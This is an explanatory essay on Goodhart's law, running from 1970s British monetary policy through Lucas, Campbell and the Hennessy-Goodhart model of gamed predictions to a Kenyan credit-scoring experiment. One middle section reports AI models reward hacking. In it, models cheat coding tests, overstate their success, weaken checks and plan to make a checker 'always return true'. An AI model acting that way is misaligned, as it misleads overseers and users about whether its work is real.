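# How economists and social scientists have responded to machine learning's use of Goodhart's law

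## Goodhart's law in economics and in machine learning

According to Goodhart's law, a statistical relationship tends to break down once somebody tries to use it for control. Charles Goodhart, then an economist at the Bank of England, proposed it in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy. In 1997 the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave it the form most people now quote: a measure that becomes a target ceases to be a good measure. Machine-learning researchers now use the law to explain why a system trained to score highly on some measure may not do what its designers wanted. Economists and social scientists have responded with models and objections, and have borrowed a few ideas in return. The two groups may not mean the same thing by the law, and some of the confusion dates back to the British episode that prompted it.

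### British money, 1970 to 1975

Monetary policy of the period rested on the hope that the amount of money people want to hold depends in a steady way on incomes, prices and interest rates. If it does, a central bank can influence spending, and so inflation, by controlling the stock of money. In 1970 Goodhart and his Bank colleague Andrew Crockett looked for such a relationship in British data, and according to *Changing Fortunes of Central Banking* (2018) their first results suggested quite a stable one. Two years later another Bank economist judged equations of this type accurate enough "to be a useful guide for monetary policy".

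In 1971, under a reform called Competition and Credit Control, the Bank had already dropped its ceilings on bank lending and ended the cartel through which the big banks fixed their interest rates. Officials meant to control credit through interest rates and market operations instead.

In *The demand for money in the United Kingdom*, a 1974 Bank research paper, Hacche fitted the equations to data from late 1963 to the third quarter of 1971 and used them to predict the next ten quarters. The equation for M3, a broad measure of money that includes interest-bearing deposits, predicted too little growth in nine of the ten quarters, and in eight of those the error was more than twice its usual size. The predictions for companies' holdings were worse, with an error of more than 11% in the third quarter of 1973. The equation for M1, a narrow measure made up mostly of cash and current accounts, did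 much better, with errors more than twice their usual size in only two quarters.

Goodhart (2014) gave a full explanation decades later in *Competition and Credit Control*. Under the cartel, the gap between banks' lending and deposit rates had never changed, so no equation fitted to those years could show what would happen if it did. Goodhart recalls that once banks were free to compete for market share, they bid up deposit rates while holding lending rates down. At times the gap turned negative, so a company could profit by borrowing from one bank and depositing the money at another. This practice was known as the merry-go-round, and each round added to M3, which grew at an annual rate of almost 30% in one half of 1973. One of the Bank's main tools for restricting banks' funds made the problem worse by narrowing the gap further.

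Goodhart presented the law in July 1975 at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney, writing that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once pressure is put on it "for control purposes". The Reserve Bank of Australia (1990) lists the paper in its bibliography as the first to mention "Goodhart's Law". The abstract to Goodhart (1984), a reprint of the paper in *Problems of Monetary Management*, describes the experience of running the new system as "troublesome and at times unhappy". In *Goodhart's law* (2018), Goodhart adds that many countries had targeted whichever monetary aggregate had so far tracked nominal income best, and that the relationships seemed to fail most badly for exactly those aggregates. He calls the line humorous and throwaway, based on "just some limited empirical observation". Its fame seems to have surprised him, since Radix UK's *Big data*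 reports his remark that he is better known for it than for hundreds of more serious articles.

The British case fits the law less well than it first appears. The relationship for M3, the Bank's official index, collapsed, while the one for M1, which was not an official index, held up. But the reform freed banks to bid for interest-bearing deposits, which M3 counts and M1 mostly leaves out, so M3 would probably have gone astray even if no official had cared about it. Goodhart had warned inside the Bank in February 1971 that M3 would mislead after the change and that M1 deserved more weight. Nor was anyone gaming a target, since the government did not publish one for M3 until 1976, as the documents in Needham (2011), in *Financial Deregulation in the early 1970s*, show. M3 moved because banks wanted market share and company treasurers wanted cheap money. The earlier relationship was real, but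 it depended on rules that policy then removed.

In *What is Goodhart's Law?*, Steele (1999) makes the same point with wedding rings. Suppose ring sales reliably predict births a year or so later. A government that restricts ring sales to reduce births will be disappointed, because couples can marry without rings and have children without marrying. The correlation was not spurious, but it held only as long as nobody tried to use it to control births.

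### Lucas, Campbell and the question of priority

The American economist Robert Lucas published a more rigorous version of the idea, known as the Lucas critique, in 1976. The forecasting models of the day described the economy with an equation of the form y(t+1) = F(y(t), x(t), θ, ε(t)), in which y is the state of the economy, x includes government policy, ε is random shocks and θ is a set of numbers that economists estimate from past data. Economists compared policies by changing x and keeping θ fixed. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, Lucas objected that θ summarises how people make decisions, which depend partly on the policy they expect, so a new policy changes θ. Simulations with the old θ "can, in principle, provide no useful information" about the new policy's effects. He accepted that the same models forecast well in the short run.

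Steele points out that economists can avoid the Lucas critique by modelling people's decisions, including their likely reaction to the policy. Their forecasts may still be wrong, but not for the reason Lucas gave. Goodhart's law offers no such remedy. Goodhart also thinks his law applies more broadly, because the authorities adjust their behaviour as well as the public. Authorities that have set a target want to be seen to hit it, and may change their own conduct or look away while others manipulate the figures.

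Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who studied how to evaluate social programmes, set out what people now call Campbell's law in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (Campbell, 1976). He argued that the more a quantitative indicator guides social decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more it will damage the process it is supposed to track. Among his examples, as *Campbell's Law* summarises them, are police forces judged on the share of crimes they solve. Officers put off recording complaints until they have solved them, and press suspects to confess to crimes they did not commit. Goodhart's law covers the indicator becoming unreliable, but not the damage to the process itself, which in this example is policing.

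Campbell has the earlier claim. He gave a version of his paper in Visegrád, Hungary, in May 1974, fourteen months before Goodhart's Sydney paper, and Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, credits the two men with independent discoveries, Campbell first. Priority may not matter much, though, because the idea circulated long before it had a name. Lucas wrote that little in his essay was not already implicit in Milton Friedman, John Muth and Frank Knight, and Goutsmedt, Pinzon-Fuchs and colleagues (2015), in *Criticizing the Lucas Critique*, trace the essay's advice to modellers back to Ragnar Frisch's criticism of Jan Tinbergen's early models of the economy.

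### Training as pressure on a measure

In Goodhart's account, somebody has to decide to rely on a statistic, but machine learning relies on one by design. Training repeatedly scores a model's outputs and adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the score. The designers' goals affect training only through this score, which is nearly always a proxy, a quantity that stands in for the goal. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a survey from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, lists the usual proxies: user ratings for helpful conversation, benchmark scores for competence, and automated tests for working code.

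Reward hacking occurs when a system scores highly on its objective in a way its designers did not want. In one older example, a boat in a racing game circled to collect bonus items and never finished the race. In another, a simulated claw was rewarded when a human observer believed it had grabbed a ball, and it hovered in front of the ball so that it appeared to be holding it. Models trained to spot pneumonia on chest scans learned to recognise scans from hospitals with a lot of pneumonia, and did much worse on unfamiliar scans.

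By 2026 the behaviour was common, though how common depends heavily on where one looks. Rogero collects the figures:

- In tests covering February and March, the evaluation group METR found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 attempted to reward hack in about 80% of its attempts at tasks in an early version of MirrorCode, a coding test.
- In June the software company Cursor had an auditor model review 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 Max on another coding test, and judged that 63% of the successes came from retrieving a known solution, not working one out.
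- In August the research group Transluce looked at transcripts of real coding sessions. It found high rates of models overstating their success or weakening checks on their work, with nearly 2% of the transcripts flagrant or highly consequential.

These numbers measure different things, so averaging them would be a mistake. The 80% comes from one early test, and copying a known fix is a milder offence than stealing a grading rubric. Telling a model not to cheat helps less than one might hope. In METR's 2025 tests, asking a model not to reward hack lowered the rate from 80% to 70%, while asking it to use only the methods the task's designer intended raised it to 95%. It is also unclear whether more capable models cheat more. Cursor found that they generally do, with OpenAI's GPT models as the exception. ImpossibleBench found the same general pattern, but with the Claude models as the exception.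 SpecBench found that more capable models hacked less.

### Four ways for a proxy to fail

Everything described so far is called Goodhart's law, but it varies in kind. Most later authors use the classification in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018), which distinguishes four kinds of Goodhart effect. The paper uses that term whenever optimisation causes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse.

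The regressional kind requires only random error in the measure. Let the measure be M = G + error, where G is the goal. Choosing the highest M favors both high G and lucky error. If goal and error vary equally and independently around zero, a candidate who measures 2 has an expected G of only 1. An employer who hires the top scorer on an imperfect exam should therefore expect that person to be somewhat less able than the score suggests, even if every applicant was honest. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this as unavoidable with any inexact measure.

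Extremal failures occur when selection reaches extreme values at which the old relationship no longer holds. A wind gauge may be accurate in ordinary weather but read too low at speeds beyond those it was designed for, so a rule that links measured wind to damage fails in the storms that matter most. Similarly, a machine-learning model may work on its training data and fail outside it.

In a causal failure, the person using the measure breaks the link between the measure and the goal by acting. For example, someone uses a good model of wind speeds to decide where to put windmills, but builds so many that they slow the wind. Similarly, a teacher who simply raises pupils' marks makes the marks less informative about learning.

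The adversarial kind requires other people with aims of their own. The usual example is a story, possibly a legend, from colonial India, in which the British offered a reward for dead cobras and some people bred cobras to kill them and collect the reward. Manheim and Garrabrant also place Campbell's law in this category.

They also acknowledge that their categories do not match what the original authors discussed, since none of those authors had formalized the ideas. The collapse of M3, for example, is causal because the Bank's own reform broke the link, but it also looks adversarial because the reform did so through banks and borrowers pursuing their own interests.

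### Two pictures of the same law

The four kinds reflect two quite different accounts of what goes wrong, and this difference keeps coming up in arguments between economists and machine-learning researchers.

In one version of Goodhart's law, people respond to a published rule. Suppose an insurer announces lower premiums for gym members, and some customers buy memberships but never go. Membership then becomes a weaker sign of healthy habits than it was before the announcement. Lucas's critique and Campbell's example of the police are both of this type. Machine learning studies such cases under the name strategic classification, where people change their features to get a better result from a classifier. In the usual set-up, the designer commits to a rule, and then each person, knowing the rule, decides whether altering a recorded feature is worthwhile. A good designer anticipates these decisions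 when choosing the rule.

In the other picture, an optimiser searches and no person responds to the measure. In the boat game, training found points that had always been available. The relationship between score and racing did not change; it had only ever held for the ordinary play the designers had in mind. Regressional and extremal failures can both happen this way, through selection alone.

The remedies therefore differ. A designer dealing with people who adapt to a rule wants to predict the adaptation, make it difficult, or keep the rule secret. Secrecy does not help with the boat, where the designer needs a better measure or a search that stops sooner.

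Recent AI systems make the division harder to maintain. Rogero quotes the written reasoning of OpenAI models during training, in which a model considers making a checking function "always return true" so that its work will pass. One benchmark study he cites found an explicit rationale of this sort in 72% of reward-hacking episodes. The system has worked out the rule and planned around it, much as a company treasurer did in 1973, though no person is responding to the rule. An economist could fairly call that strategic behaviour, but a machine-learning researcher could as fairly reply that it is still search, and that training rewarded the plan because it scored well.

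## Hennessy and Goodhart's model of manipulated predictions

Goodhart himself took up machine learning in *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023), written with Christopher Hennessy of London Business School. They worked out how a published prediction goes wrong once people adjust their records to it, and how a statistician could correct for this. Their focus is ordinary commercial prediction, such as scoring consumer credit, forecasting corporate defaults or estimating insurance payouts. In the paper, people rather than machines game the predictions, because they have an interest in the result, like the gym members who never go.

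### The set-up

The model has two groups of people, one from the past and one still to come. Each person has an outcome y, say the amount a borrower repays, and some characteristics x, such as income and savings. The same equation links them in both groups:

y = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + ε

Here ε is random noise. A statistician sees the past group's true outcomes and characteristics, estimates a linear model from them, and publishes it. Members of the future group read the model, and each decides how far to alter their own recorded characteristics. Altering the record does not change the outcome, so a borrower who overstates income repays no more than before.

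Economists call this order of moves a Stackelberg model, and strategic classification uses the same order. Each future person chooses the alterations that maximize the predicted outcome minus the cost of altering. The statistician knows those costs and wants to publish a manipulation-proof model, meaning one that gives each person the same prediction from the altered record that the clean model would have given from the true one.

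The clean model comes from penalised regression, the paper's example of machine learning. Ordinary regression picks the slopes that minimise the sum of squared errors on past data. With many characteristics and few people, it fits chance patterns in the sample and predicts badly for new people. Penalised regression adds a penalty for large slopes. The penalty is λ times the sum of the squared slopes in Ridge, and λ times the sum of their absolute values in Lasso. Raising λ is equivalent to lowering a ceiling, t, on the relevant sum. Lasso often drops characteristics by setting their slopes to exactly zero, which Ridge practically never does. The usual argument for both methods is that slightly biased slopes predict better than unbiased ones that vary widely from sample to sample.

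### Manipulation and Goodhart bias

Take one characteristic with a published slope β, and suppose that altering it by an amount a costs ca²/2, so that each further bit of alteration costs more than the one before. The alteration raises the prediction by βa. One more small step adds to the prediction at the rate β and to the cost at the rate ca, so it pays to go on until the two are equal:

a = β/c

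When the slope is negative, the same formula gives a negative a, and people understate the characteristic. The more heavily the model weights a characteristic, the more people alter it. The formula does not include a person's true characteristics, so everybody alters a given characteristic by the same amount.

Now suppose the statistician ignores all this and applies the clean slopes to the altered records. Each characteristic adds β × β/c too much, and everybody's prediction is too high by

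Σβ²/c

This is what Hennessy and Goodhart call Goodhart bias. Each person spends half that amount, Σβ²/(2c), on producing it.

For example, suppose a lender's model has an intercept of 1, a slope of 0.6 on income and a slope of 0.8 on savings, with c = 2 for both. Every borrower overstates income by 0.3 and savings by 0.4. This biases each prediction upward by 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.5, at a cost of 0.25 per borrower. A borrower with a true income of 2 and true savings of 1 should get a prediction of 3 but gets 3.5, and is 0.25 better off after the cost.

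Every prediction rises by the same 0.5, so the ranking of applicants doesn't change. A lender who accepts the best thousand applicants would accept the same thousand as before. The shift harms a lender who uses the level of the prediction, for instance by lending to everyone above a fixed cutoff.

Ridge keeps Σβ² below a ceiling, t. With quadratic costs and the same c for every characteristic, the bias under Ridge is therefore t/c. Statisticians adopted Ridge to reduce overfitting, but it also limits gaming, and lowering t reduces both. The paper splits the resulting error into the usual mean squared error, a term (t/c)², which is 0.25 in the example, and another term that vanishes if the clean predictions are right on average.

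This result depends on every characteristic being equally hard to fake. Suppose income is easy to misstate (c = 1) and savings are hard to misstate (c = 8). The bias is then 0.36 + 0.08 = 0.44, and about four-fifths of it comes from income. Ridge would still penalize savings more heavily, because savings have the larger slope.

To get Lasso, Hennessy and Goodhart replace the cost of an alteration, ca²/2, with |a|^γ/γ and let γ grow. At γ = 50, an alteration of 0.9 costs about 0.0001 and an alteration of 1.1 costs more than 2, as if inspectors ignored overstatements up to a certain size and caught every larger one. People respond by altering each characteristic the model uses by almost exactly one unit, whatever its slope. The bias tends to the sum of the absolute slopes, which is the quantity Lasso penalizes and comes to 1.4 in the example. By the same formulas, the amount people spend on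 altering their records tends to zero. Few real costs have this shape, so the Lasso result is probably more of a mathematical curiosity than the Ridge one.

### Correcting the prediction

When costs depend on the absolute size of the alteration, as assumed so far, the statistician can correct the predictions by keeping the clean slopes and lowering the intercept by Σβ²/c, from 1 to 0.5 in the example. The borrower's altered record then gives the correct prediction of 3.

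In other settings the cost depends on the size of the alteration relative to the truth. The paper's example is financial statements, where a large company can presumably hide an extra million more easily than a small one. In the quadratic case the cost becomes (c/2)(a/x)²x, and the best alteration is a = (β/c)x. People now overstate by a fixed percentage, which in the example is 30% for income and 40% for savings. The bias, Σ(β²/c)x, is larger for people with larger true values. The uncorrected model effectively gives income a weight of 0.78 instead of 0.6 and savings a weight of 1.12 instead of 0.8. The order of applicants can now change, in favour of those with large savings.

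Lowering the intercept cannot repair an error that varies from person to person, so the slopes have to change. If the statistician publishes a slope b, people multiply the characteristic by (1 + b/c). The right b is the one whose effect on the altered record equals that of the clean slope β on the true one:

b(1 + b/c) = β

With c = 2 this gives b = −1 + √(1 + 2β), or about 0.48 for income and 0.61 for savings. The intercept stays at 1. Because the slopes are lower, people overstate less, inflating their income by 24% and their savings by 31%. The four cases compare as follows for the borrower with an income of 2 and savings of 1, whose correct prediction is 3.

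| Costs and model | Intercept | Slopes | Prediction | Borrower's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute, uncorrected | 1 | 0.6 and 0.8 | 3.50 | 0.25 |
| Absolute, corrected | 0.5 | 0.6 and 0.8 | 3.00 | 0.25 |
| Percentage, uncorrected | 1 | 0.6 and 0.8 | 3.68 | 0.34 |
| Percentage, corrected | 1 | 0.48 and 0.61 | 3.00 | 0.21 |

The correction under percentage costs also makes people manipulate less, while the correction under absolute costs leaves their behaviour as it was.

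Hennessy and Goodhart describe slopes as shifting downward, which is true of the signed value but not always of the magnitude. Suppose the model also uses existing debts, with a clean slope of −0.4. The formula gives a published slope of about −0.55, which is a lower value but a heavier penalty on debt. Because people hide part of their debts, the lender has to penalize each unit of visible debt more heavily.

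Steepening the published slope can offset concealment only up to a point. With c = 2, a published slope of −1 leads people to hide half their debts, and the recorded half then lowers the prediction by 0.5 for each unit of true debt. A steeper slope makes them hide so much more that the total effect shrinks, so no published slope can reproduce a clean slope of −0.6. Hennessy and Goodhart note that the equation may have no real solution, or two. In the quadratic case, it has none whenever the clean slope is below −c/4. When the clean slope is −0.4, there are two solutions, and the steeper one, about −1.45, gives the same predictions as the other but almost seven times the concealment costs.

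Both corrections come from formulas that fit one type of cost each. For other cases the paper proposes a general procedure:

1. Pick a candidate set of coefficients.
2. Go back to the clean past data and alter each person's record in the way that person would have altered it if faced with those coefficients.
3. Measure how well the candidate predicts the true outcomes from the altered records, and keep the candidate that does best.

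In other words, the statistician trains the model on the manipulated data that the model will provoke. Under absolute costs, the procedure gives the same slopes and the same lower intercept as before. Under percentage costs, it gives the slope formula again, but the match is exact only if there is no penalty. This is because the procedure applies the penalty to the published slopes, whereas the formula starts from slopes that Ridge or Lasso has already shrunk. The paper does not discuss this difference.

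Cross-validation, the standard check on a prediction model, would not detect the problem. A statistician hides part of the past data, fits the model to the rest and tests it on the hidden part. Here the hidden part is as free of manipulation as the rest, so an uncorrected model passes. Hennessy and Goodhart make this point in the abstract on London Business School's website, though it is missing from the published version.

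### Effort that gains nobody anything

In the corrected model with absolute costs, everybody still overstates income by 0.3 and savings by 0.4. Each person incurs a cost of 0.25 but gets the same prediction as if nobody had exaggerated. Nobody gains by stopping alone, because the lender has already lowered the intercept by 0.5 on the assumption that everyone exaggerates. A borrower who would otherwise get a prediction of 3 gets 2.5 by filing an honest record.

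The corrected predictions are as good as if the records were true, so the statistician has no reason to mind manipulation and chooses the penalty λ that minimizes prediction error. A social planner who also counts what people spend on manipulation would choose a larger λ, though the paper proves this only for Ridge with uniform absolute costs. Near the minimum, a slightly larger λ barely increases prediction error, but it lowers the slopes and so reduces everybody's spending. If the planner cut both slopes in the example by a tenth, spending per person would fall by 19%, from 0.25 to about 0.20. How much larger λ should be depends on how the planner weighs accuracy against wasted effort, which the model does not determine.

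Averaging several models also reduces the waste. Statisticians often do this anyway to steady their predictions, either by fitting the same method to many random resamples of the data (known as bagging) or by combining different methods. For linear models, averaging the predictions is the same as averaging the slopes. Manipulation costs depend on the squares of the slopes, and the square of an average is smaller than the average of the squares unless the slopes are equal. So if two models are equally expensive to game, their average is cheaper. The saving per person under quadratic costs, where the two slopes on a characteristic are β and β′, is

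Σ(β − β′)²/(8c)

Averaging may save very little. If one model has slopes of 0.6 and 0.8 and the other has slopes of 0.8 and 0.6, averaging reduces the cost from 0.25 to 0.245. But if each model uses a single characteristic with a slope of 1, one income and the other savings, the cost falls by half. Lasso often produces models that use different characteristics when data are sparse. Hennessy and Goodhart treat a half as the largest feasible saving, but by their own formula, averaging two models that give the same characteristic slopes of opposite sign could save more.

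### What depends on the assumptions

The model depends most on the assumption that the statistician knows the cost of manipulation, c. The past data are unmanipulated, so they don't show how hard it is to falsify a record, and the statistician has to learn c from another source. Any mistake about c affects the prediction. If the statistician believes that c is 2 when it is really 1, the bias is 1.0 and the correction removes 0.5, leaving half the error. Björkegren and co-authors, whose work Hennessy and Goodhart treat as complementary, ran a real-world experiment to estimate manipulation costs. Goodhart has also criticised assumed knowledge in monetary economics. In a 2026 Financial Times interview, *Demography is going to make life worse and worse and worse*, he complained that too many models in that field suppose that everybody has complete information, and said "Those models are lunacy".

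The cost of lying, c, must also be the same for everyone. Suppose that half the applicants lie easily (c = 1) and the other half with difficulty (c = 4). With slopes of 0.6 and 0.8, the first half gain 1.0 from their alterations and the second half 0.25. A lender who cannot tell them apart can at best subtract the average, 0.625. The easy liars then score 0.375 too high, the others 0.375 too low, and an applicant who refuses to lie 0.625 too low. Changing the intercept cannot correct the resulting errors in how applicants are ranked. The paper refers to an online appendix that illustrates such cases. It also cites Frankel and Kartik, whose model has a bias that never goes away because people differ.

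This affects whether the paper has modelled Goodhart's law at all. With uniform absolute costs, each altered characteristic equals the true one plus a constant, so its correlation with the outcome does not change. Only its level shifts, and a statistician who waited to see the future group's outcomes could find the new intercept by running the regression again. The data start to lose information when people differ in ways the statistician cannot see, and the main results leave out that case.

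The model also assumes that manipulation never affects the outcome, though sometimes it does. A person who joins a gym to lower an insurance premium may end up exercising, and an applicant who builds up savings to impress a lender really is a safer borrower. If half of every alteration in the example were a real improvement, outcomes would rise by 0.25, the bias would be 0.25 and the full correction would subtract too much. The conclusion about waste would also weaken, since part of the spending would have produced real improvements. A planner might then want larger slopes on the characteristics that people can improve.

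The linear form keeps the algebra short because a slope gives everyone the same incentive to change an input. In a neural network, a more flexible kind of model, the reward for changing one input depends on all the others. The general procedure still makes sense there, but the statistician would have to work out how each person would respond to every candidate model. The results also require predictions on a continuous scale. When a lender says only yes or no, applicants just below the cutoff have a strong incentive to change their inputs, while those far from it have none.

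The British episode of 1971–73 does not fit the model well. In the model, publication distorts only the recorded characteristics, and the true ones predict the outcome as well as before. In Britain, the merry-go-round deposits were real, but the relationship between money and spending broke down.

The 2023 paper also leaves out the feature that Goodhart thinks separates his law from the Lucas critique, which is that authorities change their conduct too. The statistician in its model only tries to predict well. Goodhart returned to the point in *Andrea Enria and Pedro Duarte Neves in conversation with Charles Goodhart* (2025). Enria, formerly the European Central Bank's chief bank supervisor, suggested that supervisors might be lenient about the internal models that banks use to calculate their solvency ratios, so that the ratios look healthy. Goodhart agreed, replying "Exactly."

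### Earlier doubts about machine learning

The paper opens with the 1975 wording of the law rather than Strathern's. Its fourteen references are mostly to economists and computer scientists who study prediction when people can misreport. Some of those works look for regressions that give people no reason to falsify the training data, whereas Hennessy and Goodhart assume that the training data are honest and that manipulation comes later. Eliaz and Spiegler, for instance, found that Lasso can give people a reason to misreport even when the statistician wants only to predict what they would like best, because a report affects the prediction only if Lasso keeps the characteristic it describes. The references include nothing on reward hacking or on the kinds of Goodhart effect that Manheim and Garrabrant had distinguished five years earlier. Goodhart's own contribution to machine learning is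 thus about strategic prediction, and it offers little help with problems such as a model rewriting its own tests.

Two of the references are to economists who doubt how much machine learning can do for policy. In *Has Machine Learning Rendered Simple Rules Obsolete?*, Fernández-Villaverde (2021) argued that algorithms could not replace simple legal rules. He gave three reasons, from least to most serious: lack of data, the Lucas critique and people's unwillingness to reveal what they know. He had made the argument at length a year earlier in *Simple Rules for a Complex World with Artificial Intelligence*.

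Fernández-Villaverde's rule of thumb is that a complex neural network needs about ten million labelled observations. There are 292 reliable quarterly figures for American output from 1947 to 2019. Penalised regression can work with far fewer observations, even when the data cover more characteristics than people, but Hennessy and Goodhart do not address his objection for larger systems.

He illustrated the Lucas critique with airline tickets. From past sales, a machine-learning model can estimate how travellers respond to the price of business class. Some of them buy economy and hope for a free upgrade. If the airline changes its upgrade rules, those travellers face different odds and respond to prices differently, and the airline cannot estimate the difference from its earlier data, however much it has. He wrote that "any variation in policy renders previous observations useless" unless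 the researcher has a model built on quantities that the policy does not affect, such as how much people dislike risk.

Hennessy and Goodhart quote this passage and present their paper as an example of how to follow its advice in machine learning. The cost c corresponds to the dislike of risk. It stays the same when the lender publishes a model, so the lender can calculate the response in advance. This answers the Lucas critique if somebody can measure c. Fernández-Villaverde's warning applies here too. An online shop can experiment on its customers every day, but an airline can change its upgrade rules only occasionally, and a central bank cannot move interest rates just to see what happens.

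The third doubt is harder to answer. Fernández-Villaverde illustrates it with the teaching timetable of his own economics department at the University of Pennsylvania. The department has about 32 members, and finding the best allocation of courses takes a couple of hours with a spreadsheet. But nobody has a reason to be honest about what they are willing to teach. If the department paid people the prices they asked, they would ask for more than they needed and start misrepresenting their preferences to colleagues years in advance.

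Hennessy and Goodhart (2023) accept that people will be dishonest, estimate how much this will distort their reports and subtract the distortion. This is practical where somebody can estimate the cost of lying and where true outcomes exist for an earlier group. Neither condition holds in a department. Its members also watch each other, whereas each person in the model looks only at the published rule.

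The other doubters are John Kay and Mervyn King, a former Governor of the Bank of England. Hennessy and Goodhart quote a passage from Kay and King's *Radical Uncertainty* (2020) warning that big data makes an old error more dangerous. A historic data set, Kay and King write, "does not yield a basis for calculating a future probability distribution". Hennessy and Goodhart present their 2023 paper as a simple formal model of that danger.

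The problem in Hennessy and Goodhart's model seems much milder than the one that concerns Kay and King, who write about events whose causes people understand too poorly to attach probabilities to them. In the model, the future group follows the same equation as the past group, the noise has the same distribution, and the statistician knows in advance how everyone will behave. Only one thing changes between past and future, and the statistician can calculate that change. Kay and King could reasonably say that their problem arises when these assumptions fail.

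### What Goodhart has said since

Goodhart does not seem to have commented in public on reward hacking or on AI systems that game their objectives. In 2025 he wrote a new entry on *Goodhart's law* for an encyclopedia of central banking. Recent titles in *Goodhart, Charles*, LSE's list of 270 of his publications, deal with central banks' forecasts and with public finances in an ageing world. AI comes up in this later work as an economic force. An April 2026 event for his latest book with Manoj Pradhan, announced as *The unanchored central banker*, listed AI with China and migration among the things that may affect government debt and monetary policy. When the Financial Times asked whether AI could hold prices down as the entry of China and eastern Europe into world trade once did, he said that nobody knows, "and certainly I don't". He thinks that for now AI is pushing prices up, through spending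 on data centres and energy.

Goodhart's 2025 remarks are closer to the paper's subject. Near the end of the conversation with Enria and colleagues, he himself brought up AI as a way to make bank regulation cheaper. He suggested that banks could send information to their supervisors almost automatically and in near real time, and that the supervisors' AI models could review it, with people intervening only when something was obviously wrong. The other two men were more cautious. Enria doubted that remote data could fully replace on-site inspections, where supervisors can question managers and check the quality of the figures. Goodhart agreed, but thought that a bank whose data had proved reliable might be regulated more lightly, with occasional checks.

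Goodhart did not connect this with his law, though he had explained the law to the same two people a little earlier. A supervisor's model that reacts only to odd-looking figures makes its predictions from data the banks supply, so banks would have a strong incentive to learn which figures look odd. In the 2023 paper's terms, one way to think about the occasional checks is that they raise c by making records more expensive to falsify, and the bias falls in proportion.

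## A field experiment in Kenya and models of gamed credit scores

Hennessy and Goodhart's correction works only if the statistician knows how much it costs people to alter each characteristic. The economists Daniel Björkegren, Joshua Blumenstock and Samsun Knight measured these costs by paying people in Nairobi to use their phones differently. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020) describes the experiment, and *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (2025), forthcoming in the *American Economic Review*, revises the analysis. The later paper's more modest title is fair, since people still gamed the improved rule to some extent.

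The researchers chose phones because many Kenyan lenders score applicants on phone data. Around the time of the experiment, an estimated 27% of Kenyan adults had an outstanding "digital credit" loan of this kind. Borrowers had reason to study the scoring. In one reported case, a fraudster used 30 SIM cards to work out a lender's approval rules, took $30,000 in a day and disappeared.

### Paying people to change their phone habits

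Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so they instead built an app that recorded how people used their phones and paid them through weekly "challenges". The 1,557 participants were adults who owned a smartphone and could travel to a research centre in Nairobi. The app collected more than 1,000 measures of their behaviour, including calls, texts, battery level and location.

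In each of the first 19 weeks, the researchers randomly assigned each participant either a control payment, which did not depend on behaviour, or a payment that depended on a single behaviour. For example, a participant might earn 12 Kenyan shillings (about 12 US cents) for every incoming call, up to a limit. The researchers varied the rate at random and sometimes deducted money for each call or text.

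Control weeks showed what people did naturally, and the random rates showed how far they would depart from it for money. To turn these responses into costs, the researchers assumed quadratic costs, as Hennessy and Goodhart do in their main case, but let people differ in how easily they game. A person then changes a behaviour by

a = gβ/c

where β is the payment per action, c is the cost of changing that behaviour and g is the person's ease of gaming, with a typical value of about 1. If an extra cent per text leads a typical person to send about 29 more texts a week, then c for texts is 1/29, or about 0.035.

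The estimates match common sense. The difficulty is 0.035 for sending a text, 0.48 for making a call and 1.11 for receiving one, since a person who wants more incoming calls has to persuade somebody else to ring. It is above three million for adding a second to one's average call. People who described their technical skills as advanced found gaming about 9% easier than others did. Much of the variation between people was unexplained, and the person at the 90th percentile of ease found gaming twice as easy as the person at the 10th.

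The researchers also made the simplifying assumption that paying for one behaviour leaves the others unchanged. Paying people for missed incoming calls led them to send more texts, perhaps to ask their contacts to ring, but most such side effects were too small or too noisy to estimate.

### Turning the costs into a rule

The standard rule, used for comparison, was a Lasso regression fitted to the control weeks as if behaviour would never change. The robust rule came from a procedure close to the general one in Hennessy and Goodhart's paper, which tests each candidate set of slopes on the records as people would alter them in response. Because nobody can observe a new applicant's g, the procedure drew many random values from the estimated distribution and averaged the errors. The researchers limited both rules to three behaviours, partly so that participants could follow them on a small screen.

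In the last eight weeks, participants could earn up to 1,000 shillings (about $10) if their phone use looked like that of a particular type of person, such as a high earner. The researchers randomly chose each participant's target, the payment formula and whether the participant could see the formula. People in the secret condition learned only the target and the reward. People in the disclosed condition also saw the formula and a calculator that worked out their earnings.

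For income, the standard rule paid 0.63 cents for each call made and 0.07 cents for each text received, and deducted 0.40 cents for each text sent. The robust rule paid 0.54 cents per call and cut the deduction for texts sent to 0.11 cents. It dropped the payment for texts received and added a deduction of 0.12 cents for each text sent or received in the evening, a behaviour people find somewhat harder to change.

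These incentives are weak. With the estimated costs, Hennessy and Goodhart's formula for Goodhart bias, Σβ²/c, gives about 5 cents per person under the standard rule and about 1 cent under the robust one, compared with an average payment of more than $3.

### Accuracy in secret and in the open

Björkegren and colleagues measured accuracy by the root mean squared error, the typical gap between what a person received and what they should have received given their true characteristic. The pooled rows combine eight targets, including income, intelligence, marital status and number of texts sent.

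| Target and condition | Standard rule | Robust rule |
|---|---|---|
| Income, secret | $3.55 | $3.53 |
| Income, disclosed | $3.68 | $3.48 |
| All targets, secret | $3.78 | $3.71 |
| All targets, disclosed | $4.64 | $4.13 |

When people could see the rule, the robust rule's error across all targets was 11% smaller than the other rule's, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.021). For income alone, the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.495), which is unsurprising given the size of the incentives and the fewer than a hundred observations of each rule when disclosed. The two rules performed almost equally well when they were kept secret.

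Telling participants the rule had roughly the expected effect. When they did not know it, 61% of the estimated changes in behaviour went against the incentive, so most people guessed badly. When they knew it, 75% went in the rewarded direction, though few of the individual changes were statistically significant.

The paper's main estimate is how much transparency increases error. Compared with keeping the standard rule secret, publishing it raised error by 23%, while switching to the robust rule and publishing it at the same time raised error by only 9.3% (about 8% in the 2020 version). A lender already using the robust rule in secret would see its error rise by 11% on publishing it.

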